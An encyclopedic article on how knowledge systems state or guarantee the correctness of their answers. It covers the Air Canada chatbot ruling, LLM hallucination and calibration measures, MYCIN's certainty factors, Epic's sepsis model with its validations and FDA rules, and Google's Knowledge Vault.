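# Knowledge systems that state or guarantee how correct their information is

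## What a system can promise about the information it gives

A knowledge system is a computer system that people consult for information, such as a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, a research tool for lawyers or the chatbot on a company's website. Most of these systems return an answer and leave the user to judge how far to rely on it. Some also attach a confidence to the answer, a number or phrase for how likely it is to be correct, or come with a guarantee that their answers meet a stated standard, for example that at most one in twenty is wrong. Medical researchers were attaching numbers to a program's conclusions in the 1970s. The practice matters more now that many people ask questions of language models, programs that write fluent text on almost any subject and sometimes state falsehoods in the same tone as facts.

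### What "correct" can mean

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, a passenger who had already flown could still get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew and applied, but got no refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small-claims dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

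Whether the chatbot's answer was correct depends on what one checks it against. It was false as a statement about the world, because the airline did not accept applications after the trip, as its employees later told Moffatt. It also contradicted the document it cited. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that excluded requests made after travel. A third check would be whether the answer follows from the written rules, here the airline's tariff, which contains the contract terms behind its fares. Nobody could make that check, because Air Canada relied on the tariff in its defence without producing the relevant part. The tribunal held the airline liable for the wrong answer and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

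In this case the cited page happened to be correct. Had it been out of date, an answer faithful to it would have been false. An answer can also be true while its citations do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes. A check against a document tests whether the text entails a statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the text is. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI for sustainable finance, defines a correct citation in this way. Derivation from rules is also entailment, but it usually needs facts about the case as well. For example, a rule against refunds after travel settles Moffatt's claim only when combined with the fact that Moffatt has travelled.

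Researchers on language models make a similar distinction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates errors against verifiable knowledge of the world from errors against the text or instructions that the user supplied. Google's FACTS benchmark likewise grades fidelity to a document separately from recall without one. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores of 62.1% for fidelity and 30.6% for recall for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 69.0% and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that these two models, both since replaced by newer ones, differed by about 7 percentage points on fidelity and 46 on recall.

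### Why fluency guarantees nothing

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was, but assistants of this sort now mostly run on language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training has fitted these probabilities to an enormous body of writing, so they measure how well a continuation fits the way people write. A sentence with the wrong date can fit about as well as one with the right date.

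A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that did not appear often enough in its training text. The paper derives a lower bound from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only that training should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthday facts. A system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same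 zero as a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests reward guessing.

Published hallucination rates mean little without their definitions. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 would have a rate of 25%, although only one in seven of the answers it gave is wrong. Companies may also revise their own figures for other reasons. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a few hours later 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance.

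In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then uses them to write its answer, often with citations. The answer can include facts too rare or too recent for the model to have learned in training, and readers can check it against the documents. However, retrieval does not guarantee that the answer follows the documents. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from what it learned in training and attach a citation that only looks appropriate.

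Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how much web search helps. They put research questions to several models, split the answers into claims (statements that can each be judged true or false) and followed the citation for each claim. With search, the share of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 that failed on the reference itself fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Part of the remaining problem was that many papers exist mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from the links. The figures are somewhat rough because a language model judged the claims, and it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of the decisions about content.

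### Four promises, from weakest to strongest

The weakest support a system can offer for an answer is a source to check. This may be a citation or, more fully, provenance, which is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it was changed on the way. The reader must then check whether the source supports the answer and whether the source is right, and may not check at all. Moffatt did not follow up the discrepancy on Air Canada's website. The tribunal found that reasonable, observing that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

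A calibrated probability requires less of the reader. If a well-calibrated assistant marks its refund answers "80%", then 80% of the answers with that mark are correct, but the mark doesn't show which ones. Calibration is also measured on past answers, and nothing proves that it will hold for future ones. If an airline changes its refund policy in March, the 80% measured in February may be a very poor guide to how many of the new answers are correct. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tuned or tested on and the cases it now handles.

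A statistical guarantee is a proven limit on how often a system errs over many cases of a stated kind. Suppose an assistant settles simple refund questions by itself, and auditors check 300 settled cases at random and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 cases would be at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore conclude that the rate is below 1%, using a method that misleads them at most one time in twenty. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) computes limits of this type for cases that a system clears without human review. Conformal methods, which remove doubtful claims from an answer, aim for an error rate chosen in advance. The limit assumes that future cases resemble the audited ones. Even when it holds, it doesn't show whether any single case is correct, and the few errors it allows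 may all affect the same group, such as bereaved people.

A logical guarantee is a proof that a statement follows from stated premises or rules. It covers each case separately, with no error rate, but it does not guarantee that the premises are true. If the airline's rulebook is out of date, or the customer gave the wrong travel date, the program can validly derive a false conclusion. Errors can also enter when the rules began as ordinary prose, because somebody first has to translate them into a formal language that a computer can check, a step known as formalization. If a fare rule covers deaths in the "immediate family" and the person encoding it leaves out grandparents, the system can produce a valid proof that a grieving grandchild does not qualify. This problem can arise with every sentence encoded for a company policy checker, but in proof assistants, which check mathematics, it arises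 mainly in the statement of the theorem.

The promises are ordered by how little room for error they leave once their assumptions hold. Stronger promises tend to apply to fewer questions. A system can attach a link to almost any answer, but it can prove an answer only if someone has written down the rules completely enough to settle the question.

### Measuring calibration and ranking ability

Stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely it matches the frequency of right answers. Ranking ability is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the size of the numbers. The usual measure of ranking ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence.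 AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Take three invented systems that give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Answer | Outcome | Two-level system | Inflated system | Constant system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
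| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

The expected calibration error is calculated from answers grouped into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The two-level system got four of its five answers at 0.9 right and two of its five at 0.5, so the gap is 0.1 in both bins and the expected calibration error is 0.10.

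The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require bins. For the two-level system, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, so the average over ten answers is 0.21. To calculate AUROC, each of the six right answers is paired with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

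| System | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

(The bins here are a tenth wide, so 0.92 and 0.97 share one. With bins half as wide the inflated system's error rises to 0.39, which is a known weakness of the measure.)

The inflated system ranks its answers perfectly, but its confidence is far too high, averaging 95% when only 60% of its answers are right. The constant system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling one answer from another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with the same constant, 0.6. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution (how far the success rates at different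 confidence levels spread around the average) and the uncertainty of the questions. For the two-level system, the score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

Whether a Brier score is good therefore depends on the questions. On four-option multiple choice, guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives a score of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 such questions to 15 models, and five of them scored worse than guessing would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

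Researchers disagree about which quality deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful in deployment and want a calibration score beside every benchmark result. The public reports they reviewed for nine model families contained none. Yona and colleagues would put ranking first. The answer seems to depend largely on who is using the number. A developer with a record of outcomes can repair the inflated system by relabelling 0.97 as nearly certain and 0.92 as nearly hopeless, at least while new cases resemble old ones, but relabelling can't fix the constant system. A customer who sees "92%" on a screen has no such record and can judge only by the size of the number.

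### When to act on an answer

Suppose that acting on a right answer gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and not acting gains and loses nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, acting gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(L + G).

Suppose a refund clerk saves one minute by passing on a correct answer from the assistant and loses nine by passing on a wrong one. Then G = 1, L = 9 and the threshold is 0.9. If an answer has a stated confidence of 0.95, the expected gain appears to be 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.5 minutes. But if only 70% of answers with that label are right, the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9, or −2.0 minutes, so the clerk loses two minutes per answer on average despite following the rule correctly. All ten of the inflated system's answers clear the threshold, and the clerk loses 30 minutes in total. The system ranks the answers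 perfectly, but nothing on the screen shows that the cutoff belongs between 0.92 and 0.97. None of the constant system's answers clear the threshold, so the clerk loses no time with it.

Kalai and colleagues propose building the same rule into the tests used to evaluate models. The instructions would include a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points when t = 0.9.

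Calibration puts the threshold in the right place, but the number of correct answers that pass it depends on how well the system ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as the two-level system's. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining when it is less confident, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss is still about 28%. It falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, which, by their account, no published method had reached on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

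## Medical advice with a number attached: MYCIN and sepsis alerts

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. These infections can kill a patient before the laboratory has identified the organism, so doctors often have to choose drugs on incomplete evidence. MYCIN asked the doctor questions about the patient, worked out which organisms might be responsible and recommended drugs to cover them. It attached a number to each conclusion, based on the judgment of experts. Many hospitals now run software that reads electronic health records and scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. These scores are based on the records of past patients.

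### How belief passed through MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, about 500 in its last version. One rule, in English, is that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the evidence should raise one's belief in the conclusion, or lower it if the number is negative.

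MYCIN also accounted for uncertainty in a rule's conditions. According to the instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, doctors could mark their answers as less than certain. The program multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's factor. If the stain was certain, growth without oxygen had a certainty of 0.9 and the rod shape had 0.8, the support for *Bacteroides* was 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. When a second rule used that conclusion as a condition, MYCIN multiplied again, so belief shrank along a chain of rules. It ignored conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, mainly to avoid asking the doctor more questions about weak leads.

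When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their positive factors a and b as a + b(1 − a). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the second rule removed half of the doubt left by the first. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1 but approaches it quickly. For example, ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each give 0.89.

At first, a single contrary rule in MYCIN could cancel many supporting ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), the MYCIN team's review of the method, describes a case in which eight or nine rules bring a conclusion to 0.999 and one rule counts against it at 0.8. The program originally subtracted one number from the other, which left 0.199, just below the cutoff. From about 1977 it also divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller number (here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2), which raised the result to about 0.99.

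Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who published the scheme in 1975, first intended to use probabilities. The standard tool was Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a disease after a new finding. It requires the frequency of each disease and the probability of each finding in patients who have it, and hospitals lacked the data. With several findings, it also requires the probabilities of their combinations. Most programs avoided this by assuming that findings are independent among patients with the same disease, which is often false. Shortliffe and Buchanan also noticed that experts didn't treat their numbers as probabilities. An expert who gave 0.7 for the evidence that an organism was a streptococcus would not accept that the same evidence gave 0.3 that it was something else. A single number per rule for the strength of the evidence seemed closer to what the experts meant and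 was easier to ask for.

### The assumptions inside the formula

The new scheme turned out to contain much of the old one. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, started from Shortliffe and Buchanan's definition, under which the factor for supporting evidence is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the probability after it. If one finding removes a share a of the doubt and a second removes a share b, the share of doubt left is (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting this from 1 gives MYCIN's formula, a + b(1 − a). Multiplying the remaining shares is valid only if the findings are independent, both among patients in general and among patients without the disease.

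Adams showed how tightly such assumptions restrict the numbers. Suppose that 1 patient in 11 has a disease, and that one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, it multiplies the probability by the same amount whether it comes first or second. It cannot multiply 8/11 by more than 11/8, because the result would exceed 1. So on its own it could raise the probability from 1/11 to at most 1/8, a certainty factor of about 0.04. MYCIN's experts chose each rule's factor separately, without knowing of this limit.

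The definition also makes certainty factors a poor guide to which hypothesis is more likely, yet MYCIN used them to rank organisms. In another of Adams' examples, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first gets a factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75, although the first is still more probable.

Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) went further and proved that the original definition was inconsistent with the combining formulas. He found a consistent definition based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a ratio λ above 1, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply to 5, which gives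 a combined factor of 0.8, as in MYCIN. The evidence must be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is almost impossible with more than two possible diseases, so the scheme relied on stronger assumptions than the method it was meant to improve on.

In practice the formula double-counts related evidence. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (around 1990) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl. If all three reports come from one telephone interview, they deserve much less weight than three separate investigations, but certainty factors treat the two cases alike.

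A second error concerns effects with several causes. In another of Heckerman's examples, two neighbours phone a man to report that his burglar alarm is sounding. The program's rules infer the alarm from the calls and a burglary from the alarm, and they give the burglary a certainty factor of 0.94. The man then hears on the radio of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be more confident that the alarm sounded and less confident that there was a burglary. But the rule from alarm to burglary passes on any increase in belief in the alarm, whatever its source, so the program would raise the certainty factors of both.

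Bayesian networks, which researchers developed into a practical method in the 1980s, deal with both errors. The builder draws a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and gives every node a probability for each combination of its causes. The builder leaves out an arrow where they assume one fact has no direct influence on another. The experts can also estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which they find easier than estimating how often the symptom indicates the disease. Heckerman's network for the alarm has six yes-or-no facts and needs 12 probabilities, while a full table of their combinations would need 63.

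Under his probabilities, the chance of a burglary starts at 1 in 10,000, and the two phone calls raise it to about 16 in 10,000. The rules gave 0.94 for the same evidence. The two results roughly agree, because 0.94 stands for a likelihood ratio of about 17, but a reader could easily mistake the 0.94 for a 94% chance of a burglary. News of the earthquake then raises the probability that the alarm sounded from 17% to 73% and lowers the probability of a burglary to about 6 in 10,000.

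### Good advice from rough numbers

MYCIN's advice withstood scrutiny much better than its theory did. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's advice with doctors' advice on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients actually received made a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a computer program had written some of them.

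The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also never failed to cover an organism that turned out to be present and treatable, which was true of only five of the ten prescribers. The blinding was important because several of the authors had helped to build MYCIN. An earlier evaluation without blinding had been hard to interpret. With only ten cases and a lead over the best specialist of two ratings out of 80, the study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did, but not that it prescribed better. The raters judged only the prescriptions, so the study gives no evidence on whether the certainty factors were right.

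Another experiment suggests that the exact values of the factors hardly mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that in 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding the factors in the rules to coarser scales.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
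| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when every positive certainty factor was restricted to 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. The team explained that chains of rules were short, that often only one rule supported or opposed a conclusion, and that one drug works against many organisms. Adams had likewise attributed MYCIN's success to short chains and simple hypotheses, and warned that the method might not work as well in other fields.

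MYCIN's numbers could not have served as probabilities, because many of them combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it was. For example, the rule for infected burns gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would not overlook it. This is sensible when choosing drugs, but it meant that a conclusion at 0.8 did not correspond to any frequency that anyone could check. The developers knew about the problem. In a 1976 email, Clancey complained that nobody was sure how 0.05 differed in meaning from 0.1, although a colleague was writing rules that depended on the difference.

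MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Its certainty factors spread to many other rule-based programs, but Bayesian networks later replaced them in much of the research on uncertain reasoning.

### A sepsis score meets a new hospital

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model used logistic regression, which weights each item in a patient's record, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updated the score every 15 minutes. Hospitals chose the score above which staff received an alert.

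Epic's documents give its sepsis model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUROC measures ranking ability, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

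The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the alerts, so about seven alerts in eight were false. Many of the true alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the cases it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

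The sepsis score had a clear meaning, since a hospital can count how many patients above a given score develop sepsis. When Wong and colleagues did this, they found that the score performed worse in their hospital than Epic had reported. MYCIN had the opposite weakness, because its prescriptions were good but its certainty factors had no meaning that could be checked by counting.

### Why the results differed

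Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment and which are a poor record of when an illness began. It had therefore measured how well the score predicted a code, but doctors need to know who is about to become seriously ill. Karandeep Singh, the senior author of the 2021 study, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that a definition from billing codes alone was not clinically meaningful.

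The model also used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the score partly reflected that suspicion. This can improve measured accuracy without giving anyone an earlier warning.

Patients differ between hospitals too. A later study of the first version, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One likely reason is that very ill patients have abnormal test results from many causes, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. Across the external validations listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance,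 to 0.83. These are all examples of distribution shift, which affected the model even though it was developed on 405,000 encounters.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that, unlike the original, it combines many small decision trees and targets a clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and failing organs. Each hospital also trains it on its own past patients, to address the problem of moving a fixed formula between hospitals. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 health care organizations still ran the original.

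The largest independent test so far covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recorded the scores of both versions of the model after the new one went into use. They then set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
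|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But even with local training, the same score did not mean the same thing at every site. With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites.

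Better ranking also did not always mean more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. When few patients have sepsis, even a small error rate among the rest produces many false alerts. Of 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 982, or about 39 people.

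These figures count each patient once, but nurses and doctors see repeated scores for each patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found a similar gap for the second version, with an AUROC of 0.86 when counting each patient once and 0.62 when counting every score.

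These results may even overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required that doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. It recommends that hospitals check the model on their own patients before relying on it.

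### What American regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that gives medical advice as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The first criterion excludes programs that analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The next two require the software to work with medical information, such as patient data and recognised references, and to support a health professional's decision without taking it over. The fourth, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently,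 so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued the current guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version. According to Covington, critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions not found in the law and held back new products. The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is the FDA's reading of the law, whose four criteria have not changed.

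MYCIN would probably have met the fourth criterion, because a doctor could ask it to justify a recommendation and see the rules behind it. A score from a proprietary model with many decision trees is much harder to review, particularly for a nurse who has minutes to respond to an alert. But a doctor who can follow the reasoning behind a recommendation still doesn't know how often such recommendations are right, and none of the four criteria requires the developer to measure that. Software that doesn't meet all four falls under the FDA's device rules, and the agency can ask for evidence of its accuracy. For exempt software, hospitals are largely responsible for checking whether the numbers hold for their own patients.

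## Google's Knowledge Vault: a probability for every stored fact

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a store of general facts that researchers at Google built, with 1.6 billion entries. Each entry has its own probability of being correct, so a user who looks up a person's birthplace can see how likely it is to be right.

The researchers started from Freebase, a public knowledge graph. A knowledge graph records facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). Freebase held 637 million facts from volunteers and existing databases, but it lacked a birthplace for 71% of the people in it and a nationality for 75%. They wanted to fill such gaps automatically from the web.

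### From web pages to candidate facts

Programs called extractors searched more than a billion web pages for statements that fitted one of 4,469 relations. The extractors for running text learned from Freebase. For example, they collected sentences that mentioned two people Freebase listed as married, then picked out the wordings that tend to signal a marriage. Other extractors used page structure, such as a box on a film star's page with the word "Born" beside a date. The extractor for tables guessed which relation a column expressed from the names in it. A fourth kind read the machine-readable labels that some site owners add to their pages. Page structure yielded about 1.2 billion candidate facts, text 330 million, labels 140 million and tables 9 million.

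In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) estimated that about 30% of the same 1.6 billion candidate triples were correct. Of 25 false triples that they checked by hand, only one repeated an error on the page. The other 24 came from misreading the page, such as attaching a fact about the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel.

### One fact through the pipeline

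The researchers reduced the evidence for each candidate fact to eight numbers. For each of the four kinds of extractor, they took the average confidence of the extractions and the square root of the number of sources that yielded the fact. The square root keeps very common facts from dominating. A classifier, a formula fitted to examples labelled true or false, turned the eight numbers into a score. Each relation had its own classifier because an extractor may work well for birth dates but badly for employers.

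Freebase supplied a second kind of evidence, a prior probability computed without the web pages. One method looked for chains of links that often accompany a relation. For example, two people who share a child are often married. Guessing that someone attended the same college as a sibling was right 55% of the time. Another method trained a neural network to predict missing links from known ones. Combined, the two methods had an AUROC of 0.91, close to the extractors' 0.93.

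Consider the triple (Barry Richter, educated at, University of Wisconsin–Madison), which two pages supported. According to one, Richter, an ice hockey player, accepted a scholarship to the University of Wisconsin and played there for four years. The other listed him among former university teammates. Suppose the text extractor gave these pages confidences of 0.3 and 0.2. The extractor's two numbers are then √2, or about 1.41, and 0.25, and the other six are zero. Suppose also that the classifier turns these eight numbers into a score s of −0.4.

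The researchers converted this score, s, into a probability with Platt scaling. The formula is 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen on separate labelled facts so that the results match the observed frequencies. If a is 2 and b is −1, the result is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 0.14. The steps leading to this result are invented, but the real extractors did produce a probability of 0.14. That seems low for a fact that a human reader of the first page would hardly doubt.

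Freebase also recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison. When the final classifier combined the prior with the extractions, the probability rose to 0.61, moving the odds from about 6 to 1 against the fact to about 3 to 2 in its favour. The prior helps with typical facts, but for the same reason it can mislead about unusual ones. If an extractor had wrongly recorded that a Madison native who studied in Boston had attended the university, the birthplace would have raised the probability assigned to that false claim too.

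### Grading against an incomplete answer key

Training the classifiers and testing their calibration required millions of triples already labelled true or false. The researchers generated these labels from Freebase using the local closed world assumption. A triple counts as true if Freebase contains it, and as false if Freebase has only other objects for the same subject and relation. For example, Freebase lists Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, so a triple that gives Kenya is labelled false. If Freebase has no object for that subject and relation, as with a person whose birthplace isn't recorded, the triple gets no label and is left out of both training and testing.

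The rule works for relations with a single answer, such as a date of birth. It fails when Freebase's list of answers is incomplete. Freebase often named about five actors for a film with a cast of 10 to 20, so a correct sixth name counted as an error. In their fusion study, Dong and colleagues examined 20 triples that the rule labelled false but a related method had given a probability of 1.0. Ten were correct. Five of these were additional answers missing from Freebase, and the other five were more specific or more general than Freebase's answer, such as New York City in place of the USA. Of the remaining ten, eight were extraction errors, one was due to a mistake in Freebase, and one could not be settled.

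The Vault held 324 million facts with an estimated probability of 0.7 or higher, including 271 million at 0.9 or higher. About a third of these 271 million were not already in Freebase. Without the prior, only about 100 million facts would have reached 0.9. In the calibration test, about 90% of the triples with a probability of 0.9 were true.

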